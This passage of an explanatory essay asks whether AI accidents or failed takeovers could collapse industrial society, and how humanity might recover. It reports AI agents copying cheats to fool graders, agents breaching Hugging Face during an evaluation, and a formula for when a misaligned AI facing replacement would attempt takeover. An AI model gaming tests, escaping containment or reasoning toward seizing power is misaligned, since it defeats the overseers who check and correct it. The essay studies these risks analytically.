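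The same experiments give reasons for optimism. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing different models in a network might therefore limit the spread of cheating, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than a GPT model did. Warnings from honest agents also greatly reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after a second. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

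Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, the cheating harmed nobody, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent that copies a trick to pass a broken test might not copy one that trips a circuit breaker in a substation. But a similar pattern has appeared in a swarm of 100 research agents. The technology site tbreak, summarising a paper from September 2026, reported that after one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, the trick spread through a shared library and helped the agents clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating.

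### Routes to a much larger disaster

The 2003 blackout ended within days because protective relays kept equipment from being damaged. A blackout lasting a year or more would require physical damage to equipment that is slow to replace, especially large transformers, which manufacturers build to order and can take years to deliver. An AI controller would have to push equipment past its limits while the protection also failed. This would have to happen in many regions, or undamaged regions could send crews and spare parts. Many regions could fail together if the same AI model controlled their grids. But many protective devices are simple and separate from the control software, so a software fault alone should not disable them. A long blackout becomes more plausible if utilities let the AI that runs the grid control the protective devices too.

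*Military escalation.* In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An AI system that gave commanders false information with high confidence, or two automated systems that reacted to each other as the trading programs did in 2010, could leave no time for such a judgement. Far less has to go wrong for this route than for the others. Turchin and Denkenberger note that a computer virus could be a global danger even if it infected only a few nuclear weapons control systems, and that a state might build such a virus as a weapon and then lose control of it. Missile launches have no equivalent of the five-second pause in trading in 2010, and the damage would be physical and immediate. However, nuclear-armed states know about false alarms and have strong reasons to keep people in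 charge of launch decisions.

An automated laboratory could make a pathogen more dangerous than its operators intended, and a lapse in containment could let it out. Many researchers suspect that the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was so similar to a strain from about 1950. Of the routes, this is the least developed as an accident. Most discussions of AI and biology are about people who want to cause harm, and Turchin and Denkenberger likewise list AI in dangerous biotechnology under terrorism. A pandemic would leave power stations and chip plants standing, so it would halt AI only if too many skilled workers died or stayed at home for the plants to run.

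People might do the worst damage themselves while trying to stop an AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. Nuclear explosions in space would produce electromagnetic pulses that might disable electronics on the ground. The effect on data centres is very uncertain because buildings provide shielding, but the damage to power grids could be catastrophic. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike. A global internet shutdown would disrupt industrial control systems, finance and public safety. It would probably be incomplete, and it would contain the AI without removing it. Specialised AI programs that hunted the rogue AI or competed with it for computing power might also escape control. Vermeer concluded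 that none of these options was likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan together before a crisis.

Vermeer was considering an AI that can survive without people, and that threat might justify some of these harms. But a government could set civilisation back by using such a measure against something much less serious, because it might not know what it was facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise asked participants to advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. After Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion into its systems, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own agents were behind it. A government under attack might not wait that long to respond. This is also the only route in which someone deliberately targets the infrastructure that AI and everyone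 else depend on, so it doesn't require an unlucky chain of technical faults.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The accident described so far is a single event that strikes a healthy society. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this kind of disaster with a slower one. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

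Kasirzadeh breaks the process into stages. A disturbance, perhaps a bug in one model, spreads through the connections between systems. It grows as other systems build on the faulty output or feed it back to the source. Past some threshold, the whole network suddenly changes state. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which several problems make one another harder to fix. Fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible, attackers use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

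The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses financial crises as her model. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. At first this caused no visible trouble, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Eventually reserves were so low that one shock brought down many banks. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how a bank would fare in an imagined crisis, and Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how well society could withstand AI failures.

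The mechanism fits accidents well, although much of the 2040 scenario involves criminals and governments that mean to do harm, and Kasirzadeh is concerned with permanent collapse, which is a much higher bar than a setback. Suppose utilities stop training people to run the grid by hand because the AI has been reliable for years. Blackouts would stay rare, while the damage from an eventual failure grew. The yearly chance of a disabling accident, which the worked example in the previous section held constant, could then rise for a decade without anyone noticing. Small accidents would be a poor guide to that chance, because a society with some slack left recovers from them easily.

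### Whether ordinary safeguards are enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep AI accidents in check much as they have with other technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes methods that engineers already use. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a set limit, and other methods give each program only the access it needs and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want such controls, because expensive mistakes are bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Uber sold its lax self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. A system also has to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.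 Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay describe the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as ["on track"], with work still to do.

The 2003 and 2010 failures support this view, since devices of this kind limited the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor admit important exceptions to it. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they concede that the threat of going out of business is little comfort if a company becomes so dominant that "it might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a vast scale. They regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than accidents, and recommend decentralisation and resilience. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), from the Berkman Klein Center, introduces their later essay for the Knight Institute, which sets out the downsides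 of such intervention. The risk of a botched emergency shutdown gives their argument some support.

Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how quickly AI will improve and spread. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will take a long time to reach wide use. If companies adopt it quickly, there will be less time to prove each system on minor tasks first. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that some of their predictions have already proved wrong or soon will. They had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuasion. That matters because their confidence in human control rests partly on the belief that AI will not far outperform people assisted by AI.

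The Hugging Face incident gives a more direct reason for doubt. It happened during a safety evaluation, when developers are supposed to find dangerous behaviour before it can do harm, and the isolation meant to contain the agents failed repeatedly. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some safeguards for the test, so a commercial product might have been better protected. Still, a leading AI company with a strong incentive to avoid embarrassment did not notice for days.

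Markets also give companies the least incentive to prevent faults that affect many customers at once. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, more than CrowdStrike's revenue in the previous financial year, yet CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers. A supplier that pays for only a small part of the damage has too little reason to prevent it. Each customer gains from choosing the best model on the market, even though everyone becomes more vulnerable when they all choose the same one.

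Ordinary safeguards will probably limit the disruption from most AI accidents to hours or days, as they did in earlier failures. Something far worse is most plausible in military systems and in emergency responses to an AI that nobody understands, where safeguards are missing or people might override them. The risk to civilian infrastructure depends heavily on whether utilities and regulators keep the equipment that protects the grid separate from the AI that runs it, which they have not yet decided.

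## Whether AI could keep running without people

An accident that wrecked industrial society would also stop AI development if AI still depended on that society. It does today, but people who have thought hard about how long that will last disagree by decades.

### What a running AI needs

A data centre needs cooling and an uninterrupted supply of electricity. People run the power stations that generate this electricity and repair the equipment that delivers it. Backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that moving the work elsewhere is difficult because the new site needs spare power, cooling and network capacity.

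Chips wear out slowly, but they are much harder to replace than fuel. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several stages of chip production where the whole industry relies on one company or a handful. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan does much of the advanced manufacturing, a few Korean and American firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Nvidia designs the leading processors. A second chip designer adds little security if it uses the same factory or memory supplier as the first, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and manufacturers cannot approve new suppliers quickly.

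Much of the skill needed to keep AI running is unwritten. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss this in their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the quirks of a particular machine. Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, replies that companies will train AI on these skills because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

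Besides chip plants, AI needs people to mine the raw materials, climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like to see a detailed count, but nobody has done one.

### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts made the earlier point about engineers' knowledge in response to Yudkowsky's scenario in which a conflict with a powerful AI ends with everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It points out that both sides can lose a conflict. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most advanced AI last about five to seven years, and nobody would be left to make new ones.

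AI Impacts considers several objections. One is that the AI might work out how to do everything itself, but its skills would still be untested, which is the problem described earlier. Another is that the AI could use dexterous robots. These would reduce the problem without removing it, since most people have hands that could do any trade but still have to learn one. A third is that the AI might practise beforehand. People would then have a good chance of noticing, because an AI that makes chips or runs its own power grid is much easier to spot than one that lies about its goals.

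The AI might instead persuade or enslave the people with the skills to keep it running. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because there are many such people, spread across many countries. The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. But an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, and without such goals it has less reason to seek power or kill anyone. AI Impacts concedes that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar.

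Two of these answers look weak. Engineers already keep power stations and chip plants running for wages, often without knowing who uses the product, so an AI with money and front companies would not have to persuade each of them to support it. Practice may also soon stop looking suspicious. Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI is good enough, and they would then be openly giving the AI its practice and paying for it.

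### Scavenged chips and simple robots

Safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks an AI could survive with far less than today's industry. In an online exchange, he imagined that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, repair each other, and build more robots from spare parts.

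Byrnes argued that little in this scenario would break soon. Solar panels can work for 30 years. GPUs reportedly last for decades, and an AI that could not replace them would keep them clean and unusually cool. It could find some GPUs in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres. The robots would not need to be sophisticated, since students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

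The AI would still have to make chips eventually. Byrnes thinks it could use a much simpler supply chain than ours, which companies have designed for low cost. Electron-beam equipment can draw finer circuits than ASML's machines, and he considers it vastly easier to build, though it is extremely slow. No human company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with it to compensate, but an AI with no competitors and no deadline might.

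Byrnes's opponent in the exchange replied that the robots, chips and panels all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it, and that power grids would collapse within days. The opponent had earlier guessed that an AI that seized power before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels so that the AI would not need a grid. Many home panels do switch off when the grid fails, but he thought a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The opponent had missed that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, slowly and painfully.

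The two sides mostly agreed once they had settled where the electricity came from. Chip lifetime matters less than it first appears. If chips fail at random and last L years on average, the share still working after t years is e^(−t/L).

| Average chip life | Working after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 19% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 30 years | 72% | 51% | 19% |

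Real chips would probably wear out closer together than this, which would make the long-run figures too high. If 0.02 per cent of 100 million chips still worked after half a century with no new ones made, about 20,000 would be left. They could run about 20,000 AIs as capable as a talented engineer if each AI needed only one chip, but they would be nearly useless if each needed a large data centre.

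Whether AI could keep running without people depends more on how much computing a capable AI needs than on how long a GPU lasts. The most capable models currently run in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that capable AI would depend less on such data centres if it came to need fewer resources. Its survival would also depend on whether robots can repair one another with scavenged parts, and whether the AI could learn to make chips before its stock ran down.

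Unlike a setback, Byrnes's scenario has no people in it, which favours the AI. After a setback, billions of survivors would want the same solar panels and batteries, and many would be hostile to a colony of robots. The AI would also need a working robot and an independent power supply from the start, because a model in a data centre that has lost power can't send anything out to look for solar panels.

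### Robots and forecasts

The best recent evidence on robots is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or publicity. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If the entire world supply of these went into humanoid robots, manufacturers could make about 500,000 robots a year.

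Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work and demand for them surged. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At 10 million a year, building 30 million robots would take three more years. That would be roughly enough to replace the workers in Cotra's guess if each robot did one person's job and none broke down. The estimate also assumes that people run the factories. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its humanoid factory in the United States.

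Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI could make them useful quickly. Lee gives more weight to the hardware. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is a poor substitute for a person who can work for decades, and robot hands are far clumsier than human ones. He also expects automation to stop just short of completion, because it is often cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay someone to do the rest. Most routine work in chip plants is probably automated already, and the remaining workers are there to fix things when they go wrong, which is the skill an AI on its own would need most.

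In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring progress by what would happen to an industry's output if everyone in it stopped working. So far, output would always have fallen to zero, because machines such as tractors need people to operate them. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce anything. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. Adequacy in the industries that make and power AI would be close to self-sufficiency. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which is mainly about software engineering, gives forecasts for a version of parity that also covers fighting wars.

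| Who | Milestone | Forecast in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Likelier than not within 10 years, possibly within 5 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 |
| Redwood Research | Parity in AI production and war | Median late 2034 |

Cotra's median date for parity is mid-2032. Adequacy comes before parity, so her estimate suggests that AI could first keep running without people, though only barely, some time before then. She also allows for a second path, in which very intelligent AI invents tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, and hardly needs humanoid robots.

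Cotra's view seems more plausible on the AI's abilities, and Lee's on how long it would take to install machines everywhere they are needed. The difference matters a great deal because, at the 1 per cent yearly accident risk used in the earlier worked example, the probability of a setback is about 10 per cent over ten years of dependence and about 40 per cent over fifty. Both Cotra and Lee say they would change their minds if robots improved much faster or slower than they expect, so the next two or three years should narrow the disagreement.

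### Before and after independence

Self-sufficiency is a sensible dividing line because, once AI is self-sufficient, a collapse of human society would no longer stop it. AI systems could keep copying and improving themselves. The collapse would be a disaster for people, but it would not count as a setback here because frontier AI development would continue.

Whether AI could keep running without people matters most for extinction. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND's researchers listed the ability to survive without human maintainers among four things an AI would need before it could threaten extinction. An AI could take over earlier, while people still did the physical work, and then replace them gradually. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it would have no reason to hurry.

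AI could keep running without full automation. Cotra suggests a halfway stage in which people with cameras and earpieces do physical work they needn't understand, under an AI's direction. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he expects it would need tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. If it ever took only a few thousand people, willing helpers or hostages would be enough.

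AI that could keep running without people might still be unable to recover from a disaster. Cotra defines self-sufficiency for a case in which everybody dies but the factories, mines and power stations are intact. Most of the accidents that could cause a setback damage that infrastructure. Robots that can maintain a working grid may be unable to restart a dead one, because they and the data centres that control them need power. AI could therefore remain vulnerable to a long blackout or a nuclear war for years after it stops needing human workers.

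### An AI that can't afford to wait

A misaligned AI that understood its dependence on people would seem to have good reason to wait until it no longer needed them before acting against them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes an unusually peaceful version, in which an AI builds its own industry in space, perhaps on Mars, but still relies on the Earth's economy for complicated equipment. It would therefore want that economy to stay healthy for a long time.

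But waiting is safe only if the AI will still be around, with the same goals, when its chance comes. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that it might not be. Further training could change its goals, or its developers could abandon it for a better model. Suppose its chance of success is p if it acts now and q if it acts next year, and the chance that its developers retrain or replace it before then is r. If success is all it cares about, it should wait only when

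(1 − r) × q > p.

Suppose an AI's bid for power has a 5 per cent chance of success now, or 8 per cent later if the AI has not been replaced by then. If the chance of replacement is 10 per cent, waiting gives the AI a 7.2 per cent chance of success, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 50 per cent, waiting gives it only a 4 per cent chance, so it acts now, despite a 95 per cent chance of failure. A perfectly rational AI can therefore make a reckless bid for power if it expects to be replaced soon.

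The calculation leaves out some reasons an AI might wait. It might be content to let a successor with similar goals take over. It might also gain something by not fighting. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate if they are too weak to seize power, because they may have no better option. One reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* commented that people rarely try to conquer the world to get what they want, and that an AI might also prefer less violent strategies.

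An AI's fear of rival AIs or of people could push in the opposite direction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma, in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Each side then sees the other's precautions, such as a better off switch or a hidden backup copy, as preparations for an attack.

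An AI might also misjudge its chances. In the discussion of *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one commenter expected some early systems to try to break out whether or not it made sense. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave fairly rationally, while weaker ones might well be reckless. The weaker systems are the relevant ones for a setback, because an AI can do great damage even if it has no real chance of taking over.

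In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of becoming superintelligent and killing everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that give people a last-second chance to stop it. That may be true of the AI they describe, but it doesn't rule out bungled attempts by less capable systems that come before it, and companies will probably deploy many such systems.

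An AI also needs long-term goals to have a reason to wait. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that an AI has a motive for takeover only if it cares about a period long enough for the plan to succeed and for the power to be useful. An agent that cares only about finishing today's task has no reason to spend ten years preparing, and usually no reason to seize power either. The claim that a long-term planner would wait is therefore reasonable for an AI with distant goals and a secure future, but it is of little use for predicting the behaviour of models that companies retrain and replace every few months.

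### How a failed takeover could cause a setback

A failed AI takeover causes a setback only if the AI is strong enough to break industrial society but too weak to take control. The range of capabilities that meets this condition is wide while AI depends on people, because an AI that destroys the grid to weaken its opponents also cuts off its own electricity. The range narrows as AI becomes self-sufficient, because the same attack might then succeed.

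The damage could come from the attack itself, such as a pandemic or a cyberattack on power and communications, from people's desperate measures to defeat it, or even from the AI's preparations. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI would first need a robot economy about as large as the world's, with chip plants the hardest part. It suggests that building this economy might take around a year and would be difficult to hide, so the AI might secretly hack other countries' systems to slow rival AIs and avoid discovery. This sabotage could get out of control long before the AI was ready to take over.

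A commenter on the AI Impacts argument imagined someone building a particularly foolish successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that a user had told to destroy humanity. The successor plays the villain without considering the consequences, and seizes enough computing power, communications and electricity to ruin society. When it later needs maintenance, it can't reach the right engineers because nobody is there to answer and the phones don't work, so it eventually breaks down too.

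A takeover that failed because the AI wrongly judged that it could keep running without people would add to the total risk of a setback, but it wouldn't show that accidents are common. Accidents don't require that misjudgment, because software can trip the wrong circuit breakers without planning anything.

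## Whether people would survive and rebuild

An accident that disabled industrial society would leave billions of people without the systems that feed them. The number who survived and what they could rebuild would determine how bad the accident was and how long AI development stayed stopped.

### Whether an accident could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who examined last resorts against a rogue AI, also led a study of whether an AI could cause human extinction. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* explains that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

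"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for it to target everyone, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

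The team could not rule out pathogens as a cause of human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A combination of diseases might kill more people, though isolated communities would still be the obstacle to extinction.

Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere habitable. This scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

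To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and be able to keep operating without them. Vermeer concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

The study is more reassuring about accidents than about takeovers. Existential Risk Observatory objects that the team gave no reason why a superintelligent AI would limit itself to three methods, and that an AI could take control without killing many people. For example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. These are good objections to using the study as evidence about takeover, but they matter much less for an accident, in which nobody is choosing the deadliest method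 or searching for survivors.

Accidents involving something that can reproduce may be an exception. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. An automated laboratory could conceivably make such bacteria for a harmless purpose and let them escape. *Extinction of the human species* points out that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, so history is a limited guide.

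The RAND team also chose to exclude disasters that cause collapse but not extinction. But they warned that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow even if enough people survived the first disaster.

### Three ways to lose most of humanity

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has studied how likely a collapse of civilisation is to cause human extinction within about a generation. She counts civilisation as collapsed if nearly all of the world's critical systems, including power, water, industrial farming and government, fail together for more than six months.

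| People killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a pandemic) | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% (a nuclear war) | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% (a nuclear and biological war) | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

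Part of Rodriguez's reasoning is that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least a tenth of them could continue. Other survivors could live on leftover food while they learned to grow their own, a "grace period" she takes from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation. However, well-equipped European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic and Australia where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find and prepare the food. But Rodriguez found almost all of the information they had lacked in a popular survival handbook.

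In the first case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects that violent competition for supplies would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. One reader strongly disagreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the better half of the land. The Black Death did not reduce the amount of food per survivor. Another reader replied that if a plague on that scale were approaching, workers would stay away from power stations and other critical industries. This reader had looked into replacing them with soldiers and thought it wasn't feasible.

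The second case depends on the climate. After a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures might fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so people could probably still farm in parts of Australia and New Zealand. Normal farming would become possible again within a decade. Lili Xia and colleagues have since modelled the famine in more detail, estimating in *Nature Food* in 2022 that such a war could starve more than five billion people within two years, with Australia and New Zealand among the least affected countries. Their results make Rodriguez's assumption of 90 per cent seem less extreme, and they support her view that people in some regions would survive.

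With only 800,000 people left, survivors might be too scattered to find partners outside their own small groups. Rodriguez estimates that if they lived in bands of ten, there would be one band for every area about the size of Oxfordshire. She thinks people could find one another using roads, fires and improvised radios, and worries more that they might avoid each other for fear of disease.

She also offers a calculation that treats the groups' fates as independent. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45 per cent, but only if a group of 100,000 would almost always fail to keep even a few hundred people alive.

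As with the controllers, this reassurance fails if a common cause could kill every group. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a cause, such as a disease that persists in wild animals, the chance of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures are too low to the extent that the groups' survival depends on the same things.

Fighting could also spread the harm. Sociologists find that people mostly help one another after disasters, but in ordinary disasters people expect outside help. Rodriguez expects violence to fade once there is enough food for the survivors. Several readers thought this too optimistic, since groups also fight out of revenge or because each fears the other will strike first. One suggested that a partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one, because some governments could still use their worst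 weapons. That seems a serious concern for an AI accident, which could ruin economies but leave nuclear arsenals intact.

### A collapse with eight billion survivors

None of the three cases closely resembles a long blackout caused by AI. They all begin with billions of deaths, which leave more food and equipment for each survivor. In a blackout almost everyone is alive at first, so supplies run out much sooner.

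It is unclear how long leftover supplies would last. Rodriguez's article estimated that they could support billions of people for several months to a year. She later told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that food from supermarkets would last four billion people less than a week, and grain stocks perhaps another week or two. On either estimate, a blackout of a year or more would outlast the supplies, so survival would depend on the next harvest.

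In a 2024 paper, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat would fall if the world lost its electrical infrastructure. In the first year, while farmers rationed the remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. After those stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 per cent lower than today. Some of the most industrialised farming regions could lose up to 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose much less.

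These losses would be terrible, but humanity could survive them. People directly eat only a little more than half of the calories in the world's crops, and most of the rest goes to animals or fuel, so a harvest of half the usual size could in principle feed most of humanity. But few trains or lorries would be working to carry grain from the countryside to the cities. Hundreds of millions of people could starve, perhaps billions, depending heavily on how quickly governments organised transport and rationing.

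### How long rebuilding might take

In a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez examined whether survivors would regain industry. She published the draft more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She considers a very bad case, in which the survivors lose both industry and farming and have to live by hunting and gathering.

Modern humans took between 200,000 and 300,000 years to build a technological society, so Rodriguez treats 250,000 years as a rough upper bound on the time needed to rebuild one. She expects rebuilding to be much faster. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that people readily take it up when the climate allows. Survivors would also already know that farming was possible.

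The Industrial Revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once. Some historians think that ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to one. Others think that eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez assumes that a farming society has the same chance of industrialising in any given year, with an average wait of 10,000 years. The probability that it has industrialised by year t is then

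P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10,000),

which gives a 90 per cent chance that it happens between about 500 and 30,000 years. If Britain was very lucky, the average wait might be 90,000 years.

Rodriguez then adjusts for what survivors would inherit.

| What differs the second time | Speed of recovery compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memories | 1.1 to 2 times |
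| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years. On the pessimistic assumption about Britain, it is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the estimated speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the first development of civilisation, and would take between 1,100 and 18,000 years. Property rights and the scientific method might not survive among people who had returned to hunting and gathering, especially after several generations without schools. But most AI accidents would leave survivors far better off than hunter-gatherers. One reader thought that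 after most collapses people would be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years.

To get from a recovery time to a probability, Rodriguez compares it with how long humanity might last before natural causes wiped it out. If the average time to recovery is T and the average time to extinction is E, the chance that recovery comes first is

P(recovery) = E / (E + T).

| Time to rebuild industry | E = 870,000 years | E = 14,000 years |
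|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years, all of human history again | 74% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 years, with farming but no other head start | 99% | 58% |
| 1,000 to 33,000 years | 97 to 99.9% | 32 to 93% |
| 100 to 3,700 years | 99.6 to 99.99% | 81 to 99% |

Both values of E come from one study of the fossil record. The longer is based on how long the whole human genus has survived, and the shorter on *Homo sapiens* alone. According to the study, the true risk is almost certainly lower than the shorter value implies, so the right-hand column is close to a worst case for natural extinction.

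MacAskill is similarly optimistic, putting the chance of eventual recovery at well over 95 per cent even if 99.9 per cent of people die. He guided the project for which Rodriguez did her research, so his estimate is not independent support for her view. If he is right, and the rebuilt civilisation has prospects as good as ours, even a disaster on that scale falls far short of Greaves's thresholds for an existential catastrophe.

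The formula compares recovery time with the risk of natural extinction, but survivors might also destroy themselves with leftover or rebuilt weapons, or remain stuck at a low level of technology for reasons the formula leaves out. When Rodriguez published the draft, she said she had come to think stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

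### Coal, skills and birth rates

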